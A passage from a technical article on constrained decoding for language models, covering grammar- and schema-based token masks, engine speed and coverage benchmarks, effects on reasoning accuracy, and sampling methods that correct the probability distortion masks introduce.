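Paraphrase may also explain why bans do so little harm in some tests. To remove the substitutes as well, Kim and colleagues trained models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written under an instruction not to express doubt. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on AIME 2024 then fell from 80% to 43%, a much larger loss than the word ban had caused. The training may have done other damage too, because it used only problems the model could solve without voicing doubt, which were presumably easier than AIME problems.

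## Forcing output into a required format

A required format often rules out most of the vocabulary, unlike a word ban, which removes only a few tokens. At many points in a JSON object, for example, only a handful of tokens can come next. To enforce a format, the software computes a new token mask before every token, using either a grammar (a set of rules defining the valid texts) or a JSON schema (a list of an object's fields and the values each can take).

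### From a schema to a mask

The software first turns the grammar or schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as it reads characters. The current state holds everything about the text so far that affects what can follow. A state is live if some continuation leads from it to a complete, valid text, and dead if none does. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a valid token as one whose characters lead to a live state. At each step, the software:

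1. looks up the state that the text so far has reached,
2. finds every token that leads from there to a live state,
3. sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity,
4. samples a token, and
5. moves the automaton through that token's characters.

*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines the mask so that it allows the end-of-text token only if the text so far is complete and valid.

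Suppose a help desk wants each ticket as a JSON object with two fields. The `summary` can be any text, and the `status` must be `open` or `closed`. To keep the example short, the fields have a fixed order with no spaces between them.

| Text so far | Examples of allowed tokens | Examples of blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `Sure` and `[` |
| `{"summary":"Printer jammed` | almost any text, `"` and `",` | `"}` |
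| `{"summary":"Printer jammed","status":"` | `o`, `open`, `c` and `closed` | `pending` and `Open` |
| `{"summary":"Printer jammed","status":"open` | `"` and `"}` | `ed` and `,` |
| `{"summary":"Printer jammed","status":"open"}` | end-of-text only | everything else |

The mask blocks `"}` in the second row because it would end the object without a status, but the same token is valid two rows later. The mask has almost no effect on the summary's wording, and the choice between `open` and `closed` still depends on the model's own probabilities.

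This schema needs only a limited number of states. JSON in general can nest lists and objects to any depth, so the software also has to track which brackets are still open. It keeps them on a stack, where the last bracket to open is the first to close. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton.

### Computing masks fast enough

The obvious way to build a mask is to try every token. *GRID* (2026) points out that this requires parsing the whole prefix once for each candidate token at each step. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 500-token answer would need 64 million parses.

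Tokens also don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. The token `"}` ends both a string and an object. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives a Python example in which the token `oo(` completes the function name `foo` and opens its argument list. Some tokens hold only part of a character, since an emoji or an accented letter takes up several bytes. Engines such as XGrammar therefore match bytes rather than characters.

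Outlines, the open-source library that Willard and Louf describe, does the search before generation begins. It goes through the vocabulary once and records which tokens are valid in each state of the automaton. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every token except "A" is valid. After ".2", only "42" and "1" are valid, because a number can have only one decimal point. During generation, the software looks up the list for the current state.

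SynCode extends this approach to programming languages. It splits the text so far into complete grammar symbols and an unfinished remainder, and a parser works out which symbols could come next. SynCode then retrieves a stored mask for each possibility and combines the masks. Each pairing of a grammar with a model's vocabulary needs its own store of masks (*SynCode*, 2024). A longer set-up keeps the slowdown during generation to about 10%, according to *Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM-based Modeling Tasks* (2024).

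Valid tokens are harder to work out in advance for a pushdown automaton, because its stack can hold infinitely many combinations of open brackets. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that most tokens can be checked without looking at the whole stack. Inside a string, "jam" is valid whatever surrounds the string, but the token `"]` is valid only if the string is in a list, so the engine has to check the stack. With a JSON grammar and the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens needed this check. Precomputing what can follow each rule reduced that number to 120.

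XGrammar stores the answers for all the other tokens. Storing them and simplifying the automaton cut the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018. The engine also computes the mask on the main processor while the graphics processor computes the logits. As a result, enforcing a schema raised the time per token on Llama 3.1 8B only from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

Preparation then became the bottleneck, because an assistant that can call other programs may receive a different set of tools, each with its own schema, in every request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduced the preparation time for such requests from over a second to about 10 milliseconds. Its engine builds most masks only when the text first reaches the state that needs them, and it reuses parts that different schemas share. The model writes freely until it names a tool, and the engine then enforces that tool's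 schema. Generation took at most 6% longer than with no mask.

On a large collection of real schemas, these changes cut preparation time from about 5 seconds to 5 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 126 microseconds. An output would need to be about 60,000 tokens long before the slower masks cancelled out the time saved.

In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that computes the whole mask with one check of the parser's stack, however large the vocabulary. The method combines the conditions for all tokens into a single classifier before generation. They report that it computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods on grammars for programming languages, and up to 30 times faster on JSON with a schema.

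A mask can even speed up generation. Once the summary in the help-desk example ends, everything up to the value of `status` is fixed, so the software can insert that text without running the model for each token. The engine Guidance does this. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured 6 to 9 milliseconds per token with Guidance, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without a mask.

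### How many schemas the engines can handle

JSON Schema has dozens of features, such as limits on the length of a list, and no engine in those tests supported them all. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and generated one output per schema with each engine. The table shows the percentage of schemas that got a valid output. All rows except the last use Llama 3.2 1B.

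| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90 | 65 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 69 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 75 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI's interface | 89 | 29 | 12 | 9 |

The engines failed in different ways. OpenAI's interface rejected most of the GitHub schemas, but at least 92% of its outputs for the rest were valid. Outlines failed mostly by exceeding the time limits, which were 40 seconds for preparation and another 40 for generation. XGrammar accepted 69% of the largest schemas in the table but produced valid output for only 28%.

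Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 groups of features, to look for rules that an engine accepts but doesn't enforce. XGrammar let invalid output through in 38 groups, and Guidance in one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 groups, compared with three for XGrammar. Developers know when an engine rejects a schema, but an ignored rule goes unnoticed unless something checks the finished object, so it is worth running an ordinary JSON validator even on masked output.

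These results are from January 2025, before XGrammar-2. The benchmark also comes from the Guidance project, whose engine did best. A developer choosing an engine today should test current versions on their own schemas.

### What the mask guarantees

With an exact mask, every output that the model finishes is valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this guarantee on the condition that generation ends. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not ensure that the output ends or that its meaning is correct.

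A demonstration by Willard and Louf incidentally shows that output in the required format can still be false. They asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for Noam Chomsky's year of birth. Without a mask, the model rambled about a birth "in about 1895". With a mask that allowed only a four-digit year beginning with 19, it answered 1952, which fits the format but is wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

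A schema can also force a false answer. If it allows only `open` and `closed`, the model has to pick one even when a ticket is neither. Adding a value such as `unknown` lets the model avoid the false answer.

The mask doesn't account for the limit on output length. If the model reaches the limit while writing the summary, the object will have no closing quotation mark and no status. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that 96% of masked JSON outputs and 81% of masked LaTeX outputs were valid. The rest were probably cut off or produced with imprecise masks, since a finished output is always valid if the mask is exact. It helps to set a maximum length for each text field and to check whether the model stopped by itself or hit the limit.

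An imprecise mask can lead to a dead end, where no token is valid. Suppose an engine checks only the first grammar symbol in each token. After "Printer jammed", it would allow `"}`, because a quotation mark can end the summary. That token would also close the object without a status, and nothing the model could add would make it valid. Dong and colleagues criticise Outlines for a similar weakness with grammars, because it considers only the most recent symbol when a token covers several.

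The vocabulary can cause a dead end too. If a pattern allows only the number 14 and the vocabulary is Willard and Louf's five tokens, a check on characters would allow "1", since adding a 4 completes the number. But the only token containing a 4 is "42", so the model couldn't complete the number. Many real vocabularies avoid this by including a token for every byte.

When a dead end occurs, the software must report an error or roll back. A mask that is too strict causes no error, but it blocks valid answers and pushes the model towards others. Even an exact mask changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs (see the next section).

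### Does a required format harm reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared five models' answers in prose with their answers in JSON, XML and YAML. Accuracy on reasoning tasks usually fell when the models had to use one of these formats. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in prose but 23.4% when the prompt contained a JSON schema.

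Some of these losses had little to do with reasoning inside a format. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's JSON mode always put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so it gave its answer before writing any reasoning. On GSM8K, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers failed to parse, so part of its drop in score may reflect broken JSON. A mask can prevent both faults if the schema puts the reasoning first.

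Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's stricter mode, which enforces a full schema. On GSM8K, the model scored 91.7% with the schema and 94.6% in prose. On the last-letter task, it scored 86.1% with the schema and 83.1% in prose. Both differences are smaller than the variation between prompt wordings. A required format helped on some classification tasks, perhaps because it limited the model to the permitted labels.

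Will Kurt replied for the makers of Outlines later in 2024. Geng and colleagues report that Kurt blamed the losses on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. They reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Kurt's prompts. With each of the four engines, the model scored at least as high as it did without a mask. On GSM8K, its score rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

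The two sides measured different things. Tam and colleagues compared JSON with prose, while Geng and colleagues compared JSON generated with and without a mask. Asking for JSON could lower accuracy even if enforcing it does no further harm.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models questions in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% in free prose to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and to 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request.

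Some losses from the mask were larger than the average. For mathematics in JSON, the mask lowered the scores of four of the six models by a further 3.5 to 11 points. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result. It had no such trouble with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it mainly on that format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were tested under a mask only in JSON and lost nothing on average.

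### Leaving room to think

How much the model can write before it answers matters more than the mask itself. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an extreme case. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation for each token, so if the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must do all the work in one step. It then cannot solve some problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a network, unless two classes of problem that researchers believe to be different turn out to be the same. If the grammar allows enough reasoning before the answer, a suitable model can solve these problems.

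The proof covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs. It doesn't apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field, because the model can write out its reasoning steps there.

Their method, CRANE, applies the mask only where the format matters. The prompt tells the model to put formal expressions between `<<` and `>>`. The mask enforces the grammar from the opening marker to the closing one, and the model writes freely everywhere else. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems in which the answer is a formula. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas for four of the nine models.

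| Model | Answer only, no mask | Answer only, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The first two columns of results show that when the model wasn't asked to reason, the mask lowered accuracy only once across all nine models, by one point. CRANE did better than reasoning without a mask partly because it prevented syntax errors. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of valid formulas rose from 82% to 94%. However, the software limited every answer to 600 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model such as QwQ-32B.

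A second test in the same paper supports this explanation. The model had to translate 203 arguments into formal logic, and the ordinary grammar already let it reason in comments. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39% with the full mask and 32% without one, so masking the whole output helped. CRANE raised the score to 46%.

The effect of a format also depends on how hard the task is for the model. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models, without token masking, to solve hard competition problems and fill in a long JSON form covering the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. A prose prompt asking for the same details lowered Haiku's score only to 80.7%.

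Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to answers that ran into the length limit. This may explain why Lee and colleagues, who used simpler schemas, found no loss with the same model. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when it had enough room to finish. When Fan forced it to reply only by calling a function, which in practice left no space for reasoning, it got 10% of the problems right, compared with 60% when it answered in prose.

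The remedy in both studies is to let the model solve the problem first and format the result afterwards. In Fan's experiment, this brought Haiku back to 82%. Lee and colleagues used a separate second request for the formatting, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before one formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. The second request roughly doubles the number of tokens, so a schema with a reasoning field before the answer, which uses fewer, is worth trying first.

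### Training the model under the mask

Reasoning first doesn't help much when the model's preferred wording is itself invalid. If the grammar blocks "great" and "huge", a model may settle for "real", and then find that the best valid continuation is "disaster". Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, use this example to argue for training the model on outputs it writes under the mask. Their method needs no correct answers to learn from:

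1. For each input, the model writes three random outputs under the mask. The software adds a fourth by beam search, which follows several likely outputs at once and keeps the best.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output without the mask. One score is how likely the output is given the input, and the other is how likely the input is given the output.
3. The reward is an equally weighted average of the two scores, after scaling.
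4. Training makes an output more likely if its reward is above the average of the other three, and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Rewarding only the likelihood of the output would favour bland answers that ignore the input. The reverse score counters this, because a bland answer makes the input hard to reconstruct. Neither measure works reliably by itself. When the researchers used only the reverse score to train an 8B model to extract names, its result fell from 75.2 to 59.7.

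The table shows results for two sizes of Llama model, all with token masking. The tasks were to translate English into written labels for signs, classify scientific abstracts, and extract names from news text. Each task has its own measure, scored out of 100.

| Task and model size | Original, greedy | Original, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign labels, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
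| Sign labels, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Training improved on greedy decoding in every case, by an average of 9.8 points including results for a 3B model. Beam search with the untrained model was still better for extracting names, but it requires about three times as much generation.

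These results don't settle whether masks harm accuracy, because every model was tested with a mask. The low starting scores could reflect the difficulty of the tasks, and the same training might have helped without a mask too. None of the tasks involved long reasoning. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. Changing the grammar means retraining the model, whereas XGrammar-2 can prepare a new schema in about 10 milliseconds.

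## How these corrections distort the output, and how to reduce it

An exact mask makes every finished output valid, but it can make some valid outputs far too common. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The constraint accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings out of 32. The model gives them all the same probability, so each has a probability of 1/17, or about 6%, in the target distribution. With a mask, the model writes 00000 half the time.

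### Where the extra probability comes from

At the first step, both digits can lead to a valid string, so the mask blocks nothing and the model picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks every 1, so the model has to write four more zeros. Without the mask, it would follow that first 0 with four more zeros only one time in 16. The mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid string, but not how likely the model is to write one after that token.

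The size of the error follows from the rescaling. Let A be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at a given step. The software divides the probability of each allowed token by A, so over a whole string it multiplies the model's original probability by

1 / (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ).

For 00000, A is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the string's probability rises 16-fold, from 1/32 to 1/2. The mask removes nothing along a string that starts with 1, so that string's probability stays at 1/32. The mask therefore raises a string's probability most when it removes the most probability from the alternatives along the way.

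The same thing happens in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model complete a function that computes the rank of a matrix with the PyTorch library. The model gave `matrix_rank` a probability of 57.4%, `linalg.matrix_rank` 19.2% and `matrix_power` 0.2%. The first no longer exists in PyTorch 2.0, but the mask still let the model write `matrix_`, because `matrix_power` begins that way. The mask then blocked `rank`, which had a probability of 99.6% at that point. As a result, the model wrote `matrix_power`, which does something else, 57.7% of the time.

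*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends this analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens and a large one check them.

### The exact correction

Let h(prefix) be the survival probability of a prefix, here its chance of leading to a valid output. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token v, given that the finished output will be valid, is

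p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so this amounts to the ideal bias described earlier, which multiplies each token's probability by the survival probability after it.

In the example, survival is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. At the start it is the average, 17/32. The corrected probability of a first 0 is therefore 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. After a first 0 only zeros survive, and after a first 1 every digit survives equally well, so the mask alone is enough for all later steps.

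Applying the correction at every step gives the target distribution for whole strings. Each step divides by the survival probability that the previous step multiplied by, so these factors cancel except for the division by h at the start, which is the rescaling in the definition of the target.

*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that a mask gives the right probabilities after a given prefix only if every allowed token has the same survival probability. It also proves that the error at a single step, measured as the KL divergence weighted here by the masked probabilities instead of the target's, is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest survival probability to the smallest. This guarantees little distortion when the survival probabilities are close together. When they differ widely, the distortion can still be far below the limit. For the first digit, the limit is log 16, or 2.77,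 while the actual divergence is 0.75.

Calculating h exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is impossible for a large language model. Practical methods have to estimate h or work without it.

### What rolling back achieves

Rollback is one way to manage without it. Suppose a detector catches each invalid digit immediately. The software deletes the last k digits, including the invalid one, or the whole text if it is shorter than that. The model then draws again with its original probabilities.

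When k is 1, the model redraws only the invalid digit until it gets a valid one, which has the same effect as a mask. When k is 5, any error sends the model back to the start, so it finishes a string only if it draws all the digits without an error, and 00000 has the correct probability of 1/17.

For k at 2, let aₙ be the chance of ending with 00000 when the text so far consists of n zeros. Then a₅ is 1, and a₀ is half of a₁, because a first digit of 1 rules out 00000. From one to four zeros, the next digit is 0 half the time. The other half, it is 1, and the software deletes both that digit and the zero before it. So

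aₙ = ½ × aₙ₊₁ + ½ × aₙ₋₁.

Rearranging gives aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁. Since a₁ = 2a₀, the next values are 3a₀, 4a₀, 5a₀ and a₅ = 6a₀. a₅ is 1, so a₀, the chance of 00000 from an empty text, is 1/6. The same kind of calculation gives the rest of the table, where the KL divergence is again weighted by the probabilities of the actual output.

| Digits deleted | Chance of 00000 | KL divergence from the target | Digits generated per output |
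|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.072 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 1/13 | 0.0027 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.0001 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1/17 | 0 | 7.4 |

Deleting one extra digit removes about 90% of the divergence. Longer rollbacks add little work here only because half of all fresh starts are certain to succeed.

Rolling back a fixed distance works much less well on longer texts. With 20 digits and the same rule, there are 524,289 valid strings. Rolling back two digits gives the all-zero string a probability of 1/21, about 25,000 times too high.

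In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) observe that several existing methods use the same algorithm and differ only in how far they go back after an error.

### Starting again and learning from dead ends

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling. The model writes outputs without correction, and the software keeps the first valid one. For the five digits, this takes 1.9 attempts on average, which is 1 divided by the survival probability at the start.

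With harder constraints, the number of attempts needed quickly becomes impractical. If each token independently has a 1% chance of breaking the constraint, a valid text of 200 tokens takes about 7.5 attempts on average, and one of 1,000 tokens takes about 23,000. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 unconstrained attempts fitted the grammar.

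After each failure, adaptive rejection sampling records the shortest invalid prefix and removes its probability from later draws, so the same mistake isn't repeated. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) extends this with a method called CARS. At every position in an attempt, CARS uses the parser to find and rule out all invalid next tokens, including those the model didn't choose.

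Suppose the model writes 0001. Adaptive rejection sampling rules out only strings that begin with 0001, which lowers the next attempt's chance of failure from 47% to 43%. CARS also rules out strings that begin with 01 or 001, which lowers it to 6%. Both methods remain exact because removing invalid strings doesn't change the relative odds of the valid ones.

CARS stores the ruled-out prefixes in a trie, so it helps most when a developer needs many outputs for the same prompt. To produce 100 valid XML files for software testing, CARS needed 440 attempts, while neither plain nor adaptive rejection sampling reached 100 within 2,000. CARS works poorly when errors share no early prefix. If a constraint requires a particular token at position 20, each failed attempt rules out only one of a vast number of possible openings. In one SQLite test, CARS failed to produce 100 valid files within its limit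 with any of the reported models.

ASAp, from 2024, learns from dead ends in a similar way, but accounts of it differ. Melcer and colleagues describe an exact method that discards invalid outputs and starts again. Parys and colleagues describe one that writes every output under a mask and applies what it learns only to later outputs. The second version's early outputs are distorted. In the five-digit example, it gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 until that string first appears. By then it has recorded every dead end after 0, so all later outputs follow the target. A real grammar has far more dead ends, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that finding them can take thousands of outputs.

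### Weighing several drafts

The software can also correct a mask's error afterwards, because it has the value of A at every step. The product of these values is the output's weight, which is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the other strings. If the software writes several masked outputs and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, 00000 comes out 28% of the time with two outputs, 13% with four and 7.2% with ten, compared with a target of 5.9%.

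Sequential Monte Carlo applies these weights while the drafts are still growing:

1. The model adds one token to each draft, usually under a mask.
2. The software multiplies each draft's weight by the value of A at that step.
3. It draws a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so promising drafts get copied and unpromising ones tend to disappear.

The result approaches the target as the number of drafts grows, but there is no rule for how many are enough. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling is a variant that draws a token, checks it, and draws again if it is invalid. It uses the rejections to estimate the weights.

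Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) repeatedly improves one output. In Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' method, the software starts with an output generated under the mask, keeps an opening part and has the model rewrite the rest under the mask. It then accepts or rejects the new version by comparing how probable each version is under the model with how likely masked generation is to produce it.

The variant that rewrites the whole output each round always accepts a new version with a higher weight. It accepts one with a lower weight with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, so a proposed change from a string starting with 1 to 00000 is accepted one time in 16 on average. The chance that the final output is 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one round, 6.9% after five and 5.9% after ten.

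Parys and colleagues compared these methods by having Llama 3.1 8B turn 1,034 questions into SQL database queries. They counted a query as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query.

| Method | Correct queries | Outputs generated per query |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| MCMC, ten rounds | 56.9% | 10 |
| Adaptive weighted rejection, ten drafts | 56.7% | 10 |

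The four corrected methods differ from one another by about as much as repeated runs of a single method, but all are clearly more accurate than the mask. Plain rejection sampling did as well as any other method here because the model wrote a valid query about half the time. That rate is worth measuring before building something more complicated.

### Going back only as far as necessary

Rejection sampling throws away a whole text for one bad token. Approximately aligned decoding, proposed by Melcer and colleagues, tries to keep as much of the text as possible. After an error, it rules out the failed text and recalculates the probabilities. Then it goes through the text from the beginning and keeps each token with a probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one, or always if the probability rose. It draws a replacement for the first token it rejects and continues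 from there.

Suppose the model has written 01. Ruling out that prefix lowers the probability of starting with 0 from 1/2 to 1/3, so the software keeps the 0 with probability 2/3 and otherwise changes it to 1. If it keeps the 0, it still has to replace the second digit.

Approximately aligned decoding reconsiders earlier tokens only after the model makes an error, so some distortion remains. In a simulation with three equally likely tokens, Melcer and colleagues banned every three-token string starting with A except AAC. The KL divergence was 0.38 with a mask, 0.15 with approximately aligned decoding and close to zero with ASAp.

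In another test, Mistral 7B wrote texts of up to 200 tokens without a particular vowel, in response to 25 prompts. Human raters scored the quality of the texts from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Model calls per token kept |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.0 |
| Mask | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 |

The mask often led the model to drop letters or use Cyrillic lookalikes, as in "computionl modeles". ASAp scored badly because it usually ran out of its 2,000 model calls after a few words. Only one rater, an AI researcher, scored each text, but the difference in computation is too large to depend on the raters' judgement.

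AdapTrack, Li and colleagues' method, reconsiders earlier tokens at every step, without waiting for an error. After the model writes 0, the software checks both possible next digits and finds that 01 is invalid. The correct probability of the first 0, given what the software now knows, is 1/3. With each further zero the software discovers another dead end, and that probability falls to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17. Each time, the software keeps the 0 with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. Multiplying through gives

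1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17.

In general, Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack keeps the right odds among the sequences it has explored.

The AdapTrack paper reports a test on 419 functions that exist in version 1 of the TensorFlow library and need a longer name in version 2. When only the longer names were valid, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right one 18% of the time with a mask and 55% with AdapTrack. That test was designed to expose the distortion that masking causes. The gain was smaller on 1,000 files from GitHub that use such functions, where the score rose from 36% to 49%.

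On two general programming benchmarks, AdapTrack improved on masking by 0.6 to 5 points across four models. Two of them, StarCoder2 and CodeLlama, still did worse on one benchmark with AdapTrack than with no constraint. The type checker behind the mask sometimes rejects correct code, and backtracking cannot fix those errors.

With the version 2 names, AdapTrack needed about 60% more model calls than the mask. It kept most of its benefit when rollbacks were limited to eight tokens, and sometimes two were enough. The answers were only a few tokens long, so other tasks may need longer rollbacks.

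### Predicting survival in advance

A small model that predicts how likely the output is to end validly can steer the large one away from dead ends before it reaches them. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) train a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences that moves between a limited number of hidden states, to imitate the language model. Unlike a language model, it allows an exact sum over all continuations, so the software can combine it with the automaton for a format and calculate this probability after each token.

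The same calculation takes the length limit into account, so it also prevents outputs from stopping halfway through an object. In a test of function calls in JSON, 95% of outputs were valid within 128 tokens with an ordinary mask, and 100% were with a mask that counted the remaining tokens. Counting tokens added almost nothing to the generation time. With the hidden Markov model, generation took 3 to 10 times as long as with no mask, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, which also took 2 to 5 hours of GPU time to prepare.

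Dang and colleagues use these predictions to choose tokens within sequential Monte Carlo, whose weights correct the errors in the predictions. On the function calls, they report about 66% accuracy from a single draft, with or without the predictions. With eight drafts, accuracy was 71.5% using the predictions and 69.7% using an ordinary mask. On SQL queries, the predictions lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2% with one draft but raised it from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight. The predictions are therefore of little use to a developer who can generate only one draft.

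SHIM, a method from Özgü and colleagues, learns to predict survival from information the masking software already has, rather than by imitating the whole language model. The parser's state records which grammar symbols are complete, and the lexer's state records progress within an unfinished one. After `(bv`, for example, the parser has registered only the bracket, while the lexer's state already limits the operator to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`.

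To train SHIM, the researchers sample 1,000 outputs per grammar from the language model without a mask. Each token becomes a training example that includes the token, the parser and lexer states, and any partly written symbol, labeled by whether the finished output was valid. A logistic regression or a small neural network learns to predict that label. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logit of each token that the mask allows, so the output stays valid.

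The main test used Mistral 7B with 14 grammars for short formulas about binary numbers. The table averages each method's reported KL divergences from the target, this time weighted by the target's probabilities.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Grammars on which it beat the mask | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (SynCode) | 0.165 | – | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 3 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 11 | 3.64 |
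| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 12 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 7 | 2.45 |

Logistic regression did nearly as well as the neural network and was faster than the mask alone. Özgü and colleagues think it is faster because it avoids dead-end choices that force the model into long completions. The version that sees only the next token is much less reliable. On one grammar, its divergence was 0.177, compared with 0.006 for the mask.

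The comparison with ASAp is less informative because the researchers stopped ASAp after 100 outputs per grammar, long before it could be expected to converge.

The divergence figures cover only valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples from the language model. The model almost never writes `matrix_power` without a mask but often writes it with one, so an output like this could be missing from those samples. The figures may therefore understate the distortion, most of all for the mask.

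The SQL test covered only four queries. Logistic regression came closer to the target than the mask on three of them. On the fourth, the only one that joined two tables, it was further from the target, with a divergence of 0.375 compared with 0.251 for the mask. Logistic regression took 4.8 seconds per output, compared with 3.9 for the mask and 80 for ASAp.

SHIM also needs valid examples to learn from. If the model satisfied the grammar only 0.4% of the time, as with the SQLite files, 1,000 samples would contain about four valid ones. Survival depends on the prompt as well as the grammar, so a correction trained on one prompt may not suit another.

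### Measuring the distortion

If the model often satisfies the constraint without a mask, a developer can measure distortion directly by sampling without the mask and keeping only the valid outputs. These follow the target distribution exactly, so comparing them with masked outputs shows what the mask has changed. For tasks with a right answer, such as database queries, comparing the accuracy of the two sets may be enough.

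When valid outputs are rare, the weights from the mask can provide an estimate. Let W be the product of the values of A for one masked output. The average of W over many masked outputs estimates the survival probability at the start, and the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the target is

average of (−log W) + log(average of W).

In the five-digit example, the averages are 1.39 and 17/32, which gives a divergence of 0.75. Estimating the divergence this way requires no extra model calls, but the estimate can be far too low if the sample misses the outputs with the largest weights.

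Many papers instead report the divergence from the model's unrestricted distribution, which adds a constant equal to the negative logarithm of the survival probability at the start. With a survival probability of 0.4%, even a perfect sampler would score about 5.5. Differences between methods on the same problem are still meaningful, but ratios, such as one method's divergence being five times lower than another's, are not.

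### When the distortion matters

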